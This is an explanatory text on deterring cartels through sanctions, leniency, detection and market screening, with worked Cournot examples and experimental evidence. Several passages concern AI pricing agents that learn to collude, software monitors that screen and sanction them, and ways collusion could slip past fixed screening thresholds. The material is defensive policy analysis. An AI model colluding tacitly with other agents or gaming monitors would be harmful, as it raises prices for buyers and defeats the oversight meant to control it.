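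For example, suppose the impatient firms, with δ at 0.5, face an expected sanction of 300. Under the threat of permanent competition, their collusion would already have broken at an expected sanction of 156. Suppose they instead punish any breach with a single round in which each firm sells 60 units of its own product and 40 of the other, then go back to dividing the market. In the punishment round, the price of both products drops to 50 and each firm earns 600. Assume that the authority imposes no sanction for that round, when buyers pay less than the competitive price.

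A firm that breaches the market division gains 200. In the next round it earns 600 instead of 1,500 (1,800 minus the expected sanction), a loss of 900, which counts as 450 at δ = 0.5, so it keeps to the arrangement. It also accepts the punishment, because deviating in the punishment round would earn it at most 1,000, a gain of 400, and restarting the punishment would cost it another 450. Collusion is now stable at an expected sanction nearly twice as high as before.

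With this penal code, the firms' threats would sustain collusion even at an expected sanction somewhat above 356, but the firms would have no reason to agree to it because colluding would then pay less than competing. An authority that sets pS below Δπ is assuming that the firms cannot retaliate this harshly, whereas it does not need to know how they retaliate if it sets pS above Δπ.

### Taking the retaliation apart

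If retaliation holds collusion together, an authority might weaken the retaliation instead of raising the sanction. Sivachandran and Paleja propose doing this while pricing software is learning. Their method relies on the fact that an agent which retaliates must act differently after a rival's breach than it does otherwise. They measure this difference by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each action in the two situations. If an agent chooses between a high and a low price, and sets the high one with probability 0.9 after its rival has kept the price up but 0.2 after its rival has cut it, the distance is 0.7. The distance would be zero if the agent ignored what its rival did.

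During training they subtract a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to this distance. They prove that, with two agents and a large enough penalty, learning cannot settle on a penal code that contains any punishment. This does not guarantee low prices, because two agents that both charge the monopoly price whatever the other does also have a distance of zero, and they may never discover that undercutting would be profitable. The method therefore also trains each agent on invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and nothing bad follows.

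In simulations of a two-firm pricing market, agents that learned without the intervention captured 88 per cent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. With both the penalty and the invented experiences, they captured less than 1 per cent. The penalty alone removed only part of the collusion, and the invented experiences alone removed very little, so the result depends on both, including the one that has no proof behind it. The combined method also reduced collusion to about zero in a Cournot market. However, the method changes how a firm trains its own software, and a firm that earns more when its software colludes has no reason to adopt it. An authority would have to require it and check that firms comply.

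Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, changes the market rather than the pricing software. In his simulations, the software learns to cut its price after a rival's cut and raise it after a rival's increase, as the theory of retaliation predicts. He then adds an order book, in which an operator collects buyers' promises to buy at a price somewhat below the recent level. The operator offers this demand to a seller willing to cut its price far enough, and the seller keeps those customers for a limited time, however its rivals respond.

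Across 100 simulated runs in each condition, prices averaged about 12 per cent above the competitive level without the order book and about 6 per cent with it. Banerjee also forced sellers to make a deep price cut from the same high-price starting points in both markets. The cut lost money overall without the order book and made money with it, which supports his explanation of why prices fell. When the sellers had different costs, the order book closed 36 per cent of the gap to the competitive price, compared with 47 per cent when costs were equal.

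The Cournot example suggests how much protection would be needed to break collusion completely. Suppose a breaching firm could keep earning 2,000 for several rounds before competition began. Without sanctions, breaking market division would take two of these rounds when δ is 0.5 and ten when δ is 0.9.

### Leniency

Leniency also makes a breach more attractive, by reducing or waiving the sanction for a colluding firm that reports the others. The US Department of Justice introduced a leniency programme in 1978, but the department kept so much discretion that few firms applied. In 1993 it made a full waiver automatic for the first firm to report a cartel before an investigation had begun. According to Spagnolo, applications then rose more than tenfold.

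With a full waiver, Firm 1 can enter its rival's product and report the cartel in the same round. It earns π_D, pays nothing, and competes from then on. Collusion is stable only if π_C − pS is at least (1 − δ)π_D + δπ_N, which gives

pS ≤ Δπ − (1 − δ)(π_D − π_N)

Here π_D − π_N is 556, so the limit is 300 for the patient firms and 78 for the impatient ones.

| Expected sanction above which collusion fails in the example | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 |
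|---|---|---|
| Collusion no longer pays | 356 | 356 |
| Collusion is unstable, and a breaching firm still risks the sanction | 333 | 156 |
| Collusion is unstable, and a breaching firm reports and pays nothing | 300 | 78 |

Spagnolo writes that leniency can make sanctions deter cartels even when the sanctions are far too small to make collusion unprofitable. The table supports this claim for impatient firms but much less for patient ones.

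Leniency also has to be generous, because a breaching firm reports only if the reduced sanction is smaller than the sanction it expects if it keeps quiet. Suppose that δ is 0.9, p is 0.1 and S is 3,200, so the expected sanction is 320. Collusion then survives without leniency and fails with a full waiver. Halving the sanction for a firm that reports would have no effect, because the firm would pay 1,600 for certain to avoid an expected sanction of 320. The reduction has to be closer to a full waiver when detection is less likely.

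Spagnolo also finds that leniency makes collusion riskier even where it remains an equilibrium, especially if only the first firm to report qualifies. A firm that keeps to the arrangement while its rival reports pays the full sanction for certain, so it needs to trust its rival more. With the expected sanction again at 250 (p at 0.1 and S at 2,500), leniency raises how sure a firm must be that its rival will keep to the arrangement from 21 to 74 per cent. The higher figure assumes that a firm which enters its rival's product also reports, and that if both report, each is equally likely to be first.

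Spagnolo, in *Divide et Impera*, goes a step further and gives the first firm to report the fines that the others pay. In the two-firm example, the reporting firm then receives S, and the stability condition becomes

(p + 1 − δ)S ≤ Δπ − (1 − δ)(π_D − π_N)

With δ at 0.9 and p at 0.1, any S above 1,500 breaks the collusion, compared with 3,000 under a full waiver. Even if the authority never inspects anyone (p = 0), an S above 3,000 is enough. Spagnolo therefore finds that finite fines can deter cartels completely when they fund the reward. But the scheme requires firms to hold proof of each other's guilt and to be able to pay the fines.

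### How leniency can help a cartel

Leniency lowers the cost of collusion for firms that plan to confess. *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) analyses a programme that accepts confessions even after an investigation has begun. Under such a programme, cartel members can plan to collude until the authority opens a review, then all confess, pay a reduced fine R, compete for one round and go back to colluding.

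In the Cournot example with δ at 0.9, their formula makes this plan stable if the chance of a review in any round is below 300/(356 + R), which is about 0.84 when confessing is free (R = 0). Now suppose the authority offers no leniency, fines convicted firms 2,500 and can prove 80% of the cases it reviews. In their model, a case without a confession takes an extra round to complete. With that delay, a cartel whose members refuse to confess breaks once the chance of a review exceeds about 0.28. If the chance is between 0.28 and 0.84, firms can therefore sustain a cartel under free leniency that ordinary fines would have prevented.

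Motta and Polo nonetheless recommend leniency for an authority with limited resources. A confession saves the authority the work of proving the case, so the same staff can review more industries and interrupt more cartels. In their model, such an authority should waive the fine entirely when it uses leniency. An authority with enough staff to deter cartels through inspections and full fines should not offer leniency.

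They also find that a leniency programme limited to firms that confess before an investigation has no effect, which is hard to reconcile with the surge in American applications after 1993. The result follows from their assumption that an authority cannot fine a firm that has breached the arrangement. Such a firm has nothing to gain from reporting, so the limit in the example is 300 with or without leniency. Spagnolo considers the assumption unrealistic, but he concludes from it that an authority without a leniency programme should publicly promise not to pursue firms that undercut their cartel.

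Leniency can also give colluding agents a new way to punish each other. Spagnolo describes his work with Buccirossi on illegal deals, such as bribery, in which one party must perform first. Someone who has paid a bribe normally cannot force the official to deliver, but if leniency reduces the payer's own penalty enough, the payer can credibly threaten to report the deal. A reward for reporting removes this effect, because each party then expects the other to report even after getting what it was promised. Among firms, Spagnolo finds that this danger is greatest in occasional auctions and tends not to arise in ordinary markets with many small buyers.

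### Evidence from American cartels and the laboratory

A rise in convictions does not prove that leniency deters collusion, because authorities could be catching more of the existing cartels or firms could be forming more cartels. A policy that deterred every cartel would produce no convictions at all. The timing of changes in the number of discovered cartels is more informative. Better detection should raise that number soon after a reform, while better deterrence should lower it later, when fewer cartels are left to find.

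In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) derived such predictions from a model of cartel behaviour and tested them on every American indictment and information report (another kind of charging document) over 20 years. The results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. This inference depends on the model because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. Brenner studied the leniency programme that the European Union introduced in 1996 and found no significant increase in deterrence.

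In a laboratory, researchers can observe every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome run firms in pairs and choose prices from 0 to 12. Each firm earned 100 if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged the best collusive price of 9. If one firm cut its price to 7 while the other stayed at 9, the first earned 296 and the other earned 20. After each round, a pair had an 85 per cent chance of staying together, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.85.

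A pair formed a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices. Except in a group without enforcement, each undetected cartel had a 10 per cent chance of detection per round, and each member of a detected cartel was fined 200. Participants could also report their cartel, either secretly when they chose their price or openly after seeing their rival's price. With fines alone, a participant who reported still paid the full fine. With leniency, a sole reporter paid nothing, and with rewards, a sole reporter also received the rival's fine.

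| | No enforcement | Fines | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs not yet in a cartel that formed one, per round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Share of pairs in a cartel, average over rounds | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartel members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price in cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |
| Average price overall | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |

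The expected fine was 20 a round, a quarter of the rent of 80. The best collusive price remained an equilibrium in all four groups, yet far fewer pairs formed cartels once fines existed. This fits the idea that sanctions can discourage collusion by making it riskier, even when they are too small to remove the collusive equilibrium. Participants could also have formed fewer cartels because they disliked risk or breaking a rule.

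Fines alone raised the average price, because the cartels that formed were harder to break. When only the rival had undercut, participants openly reported the cartel in 29 per cent of cases, although this cost them 200 as well. In the Rome sessions, removing the option to report lowered the average cartel price from 5.03 to 3.55. Participants reported in 32 per cent of cases even when they met a new partner every round and could gain nothing later from punishing the old one. They seem to have valued punishment for its own sake. An agent that cares only about its own profit would not pay for revenge, so this effect may be weaker or absent among the agents to which the inequality applies.

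Leniency affected cartel formation largely as the theory predicts. Of the participants who undercut the agreed price, 70 per cent secretly reported the cartel at the same time, and cartels were less than half as common as with fines alone. But the average price was no lower than without enforcement. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that the remaining cartel members kept to the agreed price because they expected a long price war after a report. The cartel price of 7.02 somewhat overstates how closely they kept to it, since reports usually ended a cartel before the price war began. In an earlier experiment by Hinloopen and Soetevent, leniency made cartels less stable and lowered their prices, but participants could report only after seeing each other's prices and stayed with the same rivals throughout.

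Only the rewards brought the average price clearly below its level without enforcement. Under the formulas above, they also nearly removed the collusive equilibrium. A participant who colluded until the pair separated could expect about 1,067 points, compared with about 1,063 for one who undercut and reported at once. Participants reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the first round. Many seem to have formed a cartel to betray their partner and collect the reward. A pair could have cancelled out the fines by taking turns to report, but none did.

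## How likely detection must be

Bigoni and colleagues set the chance of detection, p, in their experiment, and every detection led to a fine. Real authorities cannot set p so directly. In practice, a colluding firm pays a fine only if several steps all succeed, and authorities sometimes penalize firms that were competing rather than colluding.

### From evidence to sanction

A colluding firm pays a penalty only if the collusion leaves evidence, someone examines that evidence, it meets the standard of proof, and the authority imposes a sanction. The p in the inequality is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The American Antitrust Institute (2018), an advocacy group, cites a rule that sets the penalty at the expected harm to others divided by the probability of "detection and proof", which combines two of the steps.

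The lysine producers left plenty of evidence in their meetings and sales reports, but the FBI began investigating only because Whitacre had made up a story about a saboteur. The table uses hypothetical probabilities to show how quickly p can shrink.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion leaves evidence | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| The authority examines it | 0.8 | 0.72 |
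| The evidence meets the standard of proof | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| A sanction follows | 0.5 | 0.22 |

If this authority counts a case as detected once it has examined the evidence, its detection rate is 72 per cent. At that rate, a sanction of 630 in the Cournot example would give an expected sanction of 454, above the rent of 356. But colluding firms pay the sanction in only about 22 per cent of rounds, so the expected sanction is 136 and collusion is profitable. Deterrence would take a sanction of about 1,650, not the 494 calculated from the detection rate.

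Improving the weakest step raises p the most. If collusion always left evidence, p would rise only from 0.22 to 0.24, but if a sanction followed every proven case, p would nearly double to 0.43.

Later steps also stopped many cases in the experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Over 90 runs, their enforcement software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended a firm only 12 times. One part of the software requests sanctions and another checks whether the rules allow them. The second part refused 244 suspension requests because the firms had not coordinated for enough rounds in a row, so only about one suspension request in twenty succeeded. Each penalty therefore has its own p, and an agent's expected sanction is the sum of each penalty multiplied by its p.

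The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs. In those runs, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. Since the lowest sanction is a warning, the first loss of money may have come later.

### Sanctions on firms that compete

An authority will sometimes sanction a firm that is competing, so only the difference between a colluding firm's chance of a sanction per round, p_C, and a competing firm's, p_N, deters:

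(p_C − p_N)S ≥ Δπ

With S at 630 and p_C at 0.6, the expected sanction for colluding is 378, which is enough to deter collusion if the authority never sanctions competing firms. If it sanctions them by mistake in one round out of ten, a firm that stops colluding reduces its expected loss by only 315, which is less than the rent of 356. At this level of S, deterrence fails once p_N exceeds about 0.036. The authority could restore deterrence by raising S to 711, but a competing firm would then lose about 71 a round, or 5 per cent of its profit, to mistaken sanctions.

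*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) develops a general theory from this difference, the detection gap. The paper is about networks that pay independent providers to supply hardware for services such as data storage or wireless coverage. A provider can save money by faking the work. To discourage this, the network requires a deposit from each provider. If a provider fails an audit, software confiscates part of the deposit and moves the provider to a lower rate of pay.

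For each way of cheating, Qazi divides the temptation, meaning what the provider gains by it, by the detection gap. The gap here is how much more likely the cheat is to fail an audit than an honest provider. The largest of these quotients is the deterrence ratio:

Γ = the largest value of (temptation / detection gap)

Honest work is the best choice for every provider, in all conditions, if and only if a failed audit costs at least Γ in lost deposit and discounted future pay. In the Cournot example, the rent is 356 and the gap is 0.5, which gives the ratio of 711 calculated above. Qazi uses the largest ratio instead of the average because a provider knows its circumstances before it decides whether to cheat. A form of cheating that pays little can still produce the largest ratio if it is almost undetectable.

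If some profitable way of cheating has a gap of zero or less, no penalty for failing an audit, however large, can deter it. Auditing less often also shrinks the gap. If the authority in the Cournot example audits only half the rounds, chosen at random, the gap falls to 0.25 and the ratio doubles to 1,422. Qazi's results are mathematical and concern a provider acting alone, so they bear on whether cheating is profitable, not on whether a cartel holds together.

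An authority can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The table compares three invented thresholds for imposing a sanction in the Cournot example.

| Threshold | p_C | p_N | Smallest sanction that deters | Competing firm's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1,226 | 12 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.1 | 711 | 71 |
| Loose | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1,185 | 711 |

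The medium threshold has the largest gap and so needs the smallest sanction, but the strict one costs competing firms far less. When the authority sets the smallest sanction that deters, a competing firm's average loss is

Δπ / (p_C/p_N − 1)

This depends only on the ratio of the two chances. An authority that can set S as high as it needs therefore protects competing firms best by making wrongful sanctions very rare compared with correct ones, even if it misses a lot of collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues similarly set their thresholds to give few false alarms, to avoid discouraging competition, and accepted that they would miss some collusion in the early rounds.

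Mistaken sanctions make up a larger share of all sanctions when collusion is rare. Suppose firms collude in 10 markets out of 100, with p_C at 0.6 and p_N at 0.1. In an average round, the authority sanctions firms in six collusive markets and nine competitive ones. If the threat of sanctions deterred all collusion, every sanction would be a mistake.

The risk of a wrongful sanction can also distort competition. Qazi notes that heavy penalties can attract agents to actions that cost more than honest work but look safer to an auditor, and assumes that no such actions are available. They are available in the Cournot example, where a competing firm could avoid looking specialised by making 36.7 units of each product instead of 46.7 of one and 26.7 of the other. This would cost it 100 a round, which is worth paying to avoid a 0.1 chance of losing 1,500 but not a 0.1 chance of losing 630. Idowu,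 Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that heavy sanctions could also lead AI agents to give up legitimate cooperation.

### Screening market data

Many authorities screen for collusion by searching market data for suspicious patterns. According to Idowu and colleagues, electricity regulators routinely screen bids and prices, and public purchasers increasingly use machine learning to find rigged tenders. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a simple program, with fixed thresholds and no language model, that looks for four signals.

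| Signal | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Synchronous move | Several firms change their quantities in the same direction, by at least a set percentage, from one round to the next |
| Variance collapse | Firms' quantities of a product stay close together for a set number of rounds |
| High concentration | One firm sells most of a product |
| Specialisation | A firm makes mostly one product |

The program measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, the HHI is 0.5 if they share the market equally and 1 if there is a single seller. The program measures specialisation with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of a firm's quantities across products divided by their average. With two products, the CV is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both and 1 if it makes only one. Market division in the Cournot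 example raises the HHI from 0.54 to 1 and the CV from 0.27 to 1, so it is easy to detect with either measure.

However, each of these patterns can arise without collusion. Competing firms may all cut output when a shared input becomes more expensive. Two competing firms with identical costs make identical quantities round after round, which looks like a variance collapse. If each firm's costlier product cost it 70 a unit instead of 50, a firm's best response to a rival selling 60 units of that product would be to make none, so competition would lead to the same quantities as market division. An authority cannot tell the two apart unless it knows the firms' costs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could base their thresholds on calculated competitive and monopoly outcomes because they had set the costs themselves.

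Firms can also collude without producing these patterns. For example, the two firms could keep their competitive market shares while each cuts its output of both products by 23 per cent, the most profitable cut of this kind.

| Per firm and round | Competition | Market division | Output cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of the product it makes cheaply | 46.7 | 60 | 35.9 |
| Units of the other product | 26.7 | 0 | 20.5 |
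| Price of each product | 63.3 | 70 | 71.8 |
| HHI | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
| CV | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Collusive rent | 0 | 356 | 144 |

Buyers pay more than they would under market division, but concentration and specialisation stay at their competitive levels, and the firms' quantities are no closer together, relative to their size, than under competition. The output cut might trigger only the synchronous-move signal, and the firms could avoid that by reducing output gradually or in turns. The researchers graded each run's collusion by its HHI and CV, and on their scale this arrangement would count as no evidence of collusion. Without sanctions, firms with a discount factor of at least 0.53 could sustain it by threatening to return to competition.

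If the detection gap for the output cut is 0.1, deterring it takes a sanction of 1,440, about twice the 711 needed for market division with a gap of 0.5. The output cut then determines the deterrence ratio, although it earns the firms less than half as much as market division. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. A screen for high prices or low total output would catch the output cut, but the authority would again need to know what prices or output competition would have produced.

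Idowu and colleagues describe a two-stage practice in which screens flag suspicious markets and investigators then examine them more closely, so a screen does not have to settle the case. Suppose a screen flags 80 per cent of colluding firms and 20 per cent of competing ones, and the investigation leads to sanctions for 75 per cent of the flagged colluding firms and 5 per cent of the flagged competing ones. Then p_C is 0.6 and p_N is 0.01. A sanction of 630 now deters collusion, because the gap of 0.59 makes the expected sanction 372 higher for colluding than for competing.

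### Estimating p for real cartels

Researchers can't observe undetected cartels, so they have to infer the probability of detection, p, from detected ones. Some early studies asked lawyers instead. *A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) cites surveys from the 1980s in which American and European antitrust lawyers put the chance of detection below 50 per cent.

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, instead used how long cartels had lasted before the US authorities caught them. Their model assumes that cartels form at random and that each has the same chance of ending in any year. The higher that chance, the shorter the average life of a cartel. An average life of six or seven years implies a yearly chance of about 15 per cent. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied the method to cartels convicted by the European Commission, and García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019),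 in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, applied it to Spanish cartels.

These estimates are upper limits. The cartels that authorities never catch are probably harder to catch than the ones in the sample. The method also assumes that cartels end only when they are detected, although members can fall out or give up. Suppose that each year a cartel has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing on its own and a 5 per cent chance of detection. Detected cartels will then have lasted about as long as if the yearly chance of detection were 15 per cent, so the method will produce that estimate. But the authorities will catch only about a third of cartels before they collapse.

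Harrington and Wei (2017), whose work García-Verdugo and colleagues review, examined both problems. They calculated that the average life of detected cartels could overstate that of all cartels by up to 10 per cent or understate it by up to 15 per cent, a modest error. But they could not separate detection from collapse either, so their estimate of a 17 per cent chance per year that a cartel formed between 1960 and 1985 would end covers both.

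Ormosi used a different method, capture-recapture, which comes from ecology. In the simplest version, a researcher marks 50 fish, returns them to a lake and later takes a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the lake holds about 200 fish. Ormosi treats firms as the fish and a European Commission investigation as the catch. The method relies on firms that the Commission caught more than once.

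His version does not estimate how many colluding firms there are. It estimates the chance p that the Commission catches a firm in a given year, and the chance φ that a firm caught before can still be caught again. A firm leaves this group if it closes, stops colluding for good or learns to avoid detection. Take a firm that the Commission catches in one year, misses in the next and catches again in the third. Once it has been caught the first time, the chance of the rest of this record is

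φ₁ × (1 − p) × φ₂ × p

Ormosi estimates φ at 0.29 for the year after a capture and 0.88 for later years. If p is 0.15, the result is 0.29 × 0.85 × 0.88 × 0.15, or about 3 per cent. The estimation finds the values of p and φ that make all the firms' records together most likely.

The 2011 working paper used 492 firms, 94 of them repeat offenders, from 110 cases. The yearly chance of detection was above 20 per cent in only three years and often below 10 per cent. It peaked in 1993, the year of the American leniency reform, and in 1998, when the Commission set up a cartel unit, two years after the European Union introduced leniency. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that these changes helped. The published version, Ormosi (2014), extended the data to 588 firms.

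Capture-recapture separates being caught from leaving the group, but it too covers only firms that the Commission caught at least once. According to García-Verdugo and colleagues, Park and colleagues (2018) object that it also ignores firms that stop colluding and later resume. Park and colleagues estimated the combined chance of detection and sanction, because some detected firms pay nothing, for instance because of leniency. Their estimate is the closest to the p in the inequality.

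| Study | Cartels | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | American, 1961–1988 | At most 13–17% |
| Combe and colleagues | European Union, 1969–2007 | 12.9–13.3% |
| García-Verdugo and colleagues | Spanish, 2011–2018 | 10.7% |
| Ormosi | European Union, 1985–2009 | Mostly 10–20%, varying by year |
| Park and colleagues | American, 1970–2009 | 9–23%, rising over time |

All of these are yearly rates, which are easy to confuse with the chance of ever being caught. The American Antitrust Institute (2014) estimated that authorities catch and convict no more than 25 per cent of cartels over their whole lives. For a cartel that lasts six years, that is less than 5 per cent a year. A yearly chance of 15 per cent would give a 62 per cent chance of being caught over the same six years. In the Cournot example with monthly rounds, the sanction needed rises from about 26,400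 at 15 per cent a year to about 89,000 at 25 per cent over six years.

García-Verdugo and colleagues argue that the upper limits are still useful because firms can estimate the rate for detected cartels but do not know the true rate. If firms rely on the rate for detected cartels, they overestimate p and are easier to deter than the true rate implies.

Using simulations with deliberately cautious assumptions, Davies and Ormosi estimate that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones. If so, the cartels that authorities detect cause at most a third of the total harm.

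Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018), in *Cartels Uncovered*, studied collusion that carried almost no legal risk. Most cartels were legal in Finland during the study period, 1951 to 1990, and many were listed in an official register. The researchers knew of at least one nationwide cartel in 134 of 193 manufacturing industries. For the other industries, and for many individual years, they did not know whether a cartel existed. They therefore treated collusion as a hidden state that the register reveals only some of the time, and estimated how often cartels formed and continued.

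Their model implies that almost every industry had a cartel by the end of the period. This is an estimate of how common cartels were, not of detection. It may also overstate how common cartels would be under an unenforced ban, because some Finnish firms probably believed they could enforce a registered agreement in court.

### Collusion without an agreement

The detection estimates cover illegal cartels, whose members made some kind of agreement. *EU Cartels* (Schulz and Dionnet, 2025) explains that EU cartel law rests on Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements. The article also covers looser concerted practices, but these too involve some contact between firms. In the United States, the law under which a jury convicted the lysine executives requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Firms that reach a high price only by watching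 and reacting to each other have often broken neither law.

Tacit collusion of this kind can leave perfect public evidence of high prices, but the case still fails to meet the standard of proof because there is no agreement to prove. If the authority can prove an agreement in one case in a hundred, p is at most 0.01 and the sanction in the Cournot example must be at least about 35,600. If it can never prove one, p is zero and no sanction is large enough. Better screening does not help, because the authority already has the price data and lacks proof of an agreement.

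A ban on reacting to rivals would not work, because competing firms also react to each other. In the Cournot example, each firm's best response depends on its rival's quantity. A ban on prices above the competitive level would avoid this problem, but the authority would have to know costs and demand well enough to calculate that level.

An authority can sometimes change the market instead. Idowu and colleagues describe a European case in which container shipping companies publicly announced planned price rises, which let them signal their intentions to each other. The Commission did not fine the companies but required them to stop publishing non-binding price intentions, which made it harder for each company to predict what the others would do.

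When people agree to fix prices and use software to do it, there is still an agreement to prove. Cases are harder when the software colludes without such an agreement, as the language models of Lin and colleagues did. Idowu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to prove whether a language-model agent meant to coordinate or found a profitable pattern by chance. They also point out that it is hard to trace a collusive outcome to particular parts of a model or its training.

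Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoid the problem by not requiring proof of an agreement. Their rule obliges each firm to choose its quantities independently, and the program infers a breach from public market data alone. A private marketplace operator could make a similar rule a condition of taking part. This would raise p for tacit collusion from near zero to whatever the screens and investigations can achieve. It would also expose more firms that are not colluding to wrongful sanctions, because specialising in what a firm makes cheaply can look just like dividing the market with a rival.

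## How large sanctions must be, and how they escalate

An authority that cannot raise the probability of a sanction has to raise the sanction itself. Rearranging the deterrence inequality gives the smallest one that works:

S ≥ Δπ/p

In the Cournot example, where the rent is 356 a round, the sanction needed rises from 711 at a one-in-two chance to 35,556 at a one-in-a-hundred chance. In the formula, S rises without limit as p falls, but in practice the law, the firm's finances and the authority's mistakes set limits.

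### What limits a sanction

A firm can pay a sanction only from its assets and future earnings. If Firm 1 distributes its profit to its owners every round, it has only its future earnings to lose. If the authority accepts payment in instalments, the most it can collect is the present value of the firm's later competitive profits, δπ_N/(1 − δ), because the firm is better off closing than paying more. With a discount factor of 0.9, this maximum is 13,000, so no sanction deters the firm if p is below about 0.027. With a discount factor of 0.5, the maximum is 1,444, and p must be at least 0.25 for a sanction to deter it.

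Driving a firm out of business can also hurt the buyers the authority wants to protect. If Firm 1 closes, Firm 2 becomes the only seller of both products. It sells B at 70 and A, which costs it more to make, at 75. Buyers then pay more for A than they did under market division, and at least as much for B.

The threat of prison can deter collusion even when a firm can't pay a fine, because a manager with few assets can still be jailed. It can also deter managers who earn a bonus from collusion and expect to leave before anyone discovers it, while a fine on the company may not. But prison doesn't help when software sets the prices and no person agreed to collude.

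### Severe and rare, or mild and frequent

Within these limits, Becker's case for saving on inspections favours the largest sanction available. Shrinking budgets can also lead authorities to raise sanctions. Wandschneider (2014), in *Four Essays on Optimal Antitrust Enforcement*, notes that the British Office of Fair Trading raised its fines while its budget was falling by 5 per cent a year.

Wandschneider also reviews Block and Sidak's argument that extreme penalties bankrupt firms, encourage wasteful private lawsuits and weaken what George Stigler called marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a lesser offence instead of a greater one. If a firm faces the same ruinous fine whether it raises its price by 1 per cent or 10 per cent, the fine gives it no reason to stop at 1 per cent.

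Another objection to heavy penalties with rare checks is that the penalties sometimes fall on honest agents. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models an institution, such as a lender, that scores applicants who may falsify some of their information. The institution chooses how often to check and how heavily to penalise falsification. As in Becker's theory, applicants respond only to the product of the two. But checks sometimes flag honest applicants, and in the model the harm to them grows faster than the penalty. An institution that does not bear this harm sets the heaviest penalty allowed and checks rarely, whereas a planner who counts the harm checks more often and sets a lighter penalty.

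A simplified version of their calculation can be applied to the Cournot example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that detecting collusion with probability p costs the authority 200p a round, that it sanctions competing firms a tenth as often as colluding ones, and that a wrongful sanction of S causes harm of S²/1,000. Each row of the table gives a combination of p and S that deters collusion.

| Sanction | Chance of detection needed | Cost of inspection per round | Harm to a competing firm per round | Total |
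|---|---|---|---|---|
| 630 | 0.63 | 125 | 25 | 150 |
| 1,400 | 0.28 | 56 | 55 | 112 |
| 3,500 | 0.11 | 23 | 138 | 161 |
| 35,000 | 0.011 | 2 | 1,383 | 1,385 |

An authority that looked only at its own costs would choose the bottom row. The lowest total comes from a sanction of about 1,400, regardless of the rent. If the rent doubled, the authority should detect collusion twice as often and keep the sanction the same. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach the same conclusion in their model.

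The result depends on how harm grows with the size of the sanction. If a wrongful fine of 1,000 did exactly ten times as much harm as one of 100, total harm would depend only on pS, and Becker's argument would hold again. Harm seems likely to grow faster than the sanction when the sanction threatens a firm's survival, but less so when it is a fine that a large company barely notices.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that an institution should not check more often than it needs to deter cheats. Extra checks only catch honest people by mistake, and eventually honest applicants stop applying. In the Cournot example, a firm that doesn't collude would likewise leave the market if wrongful sanctions cost it more than the 1,444 it earns. With a sanction of 35,000, this happens once mistakes affect more than about 4 per cent of rounds.

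### A test with equal expected fines

Chowdhury and Wandschneider (2018), in *Antitrust and the “Beckerian Proposition”*, tested whether detection and fines are interchangeable in a market. According to Wandschneider's thesis, 180 students ran firms in groups of three for at least 20 rounds. Each firm had a cost of 90 and chose a price from 90 to 102, and the firm with the lowest price made all the sales. Colluding at 102 earned each firm 4 points, while competing at 91 earned each a third of a point. A cartel formed only if all three firms agreed.

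Some markets had a 10 per cent chance of detection and a fine of 8, and others had a 20 per cent chance and a fine of 4, so the expected fine was 0.8 a round in both. Half of the markets with fines also had leniency, which let a sole reporter escape the fine for a fee of one point. The remaining markets had no enforcement.

| | 10% chance, fine of 8 | 20% chance, fine of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that wanted to collude, no leniency | 51% | 50% |
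| Firms that wanted to collude, with leniency | 54% | 65% |
| Rounds in which all three agreed, no leniency | 12% | 13% |
| Rounds in which all three agreed, with leniency | 9% | 22% |

Without enforcement, 77 per cent of firms wanted to collude, and all three agreed to do so in 49 per cent of rounds. Heavy, rare fines and lighter, more frequent ones both reduced collusion. Without leniency, they reduced it almost equally, as Becker's theory predicts. With leniency, the heavier, rarer fines deterred more collusion.

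A likely reason is that leniency changes the probability of being fined. The two fines have the same expected value only if the authority detects the cartel itself. When a member reports, the others are certain to pay, so betrayal would cost them twice as much when the fine is 8. An authority with a leniency programme therefore has an extra reason to prefer high fines.

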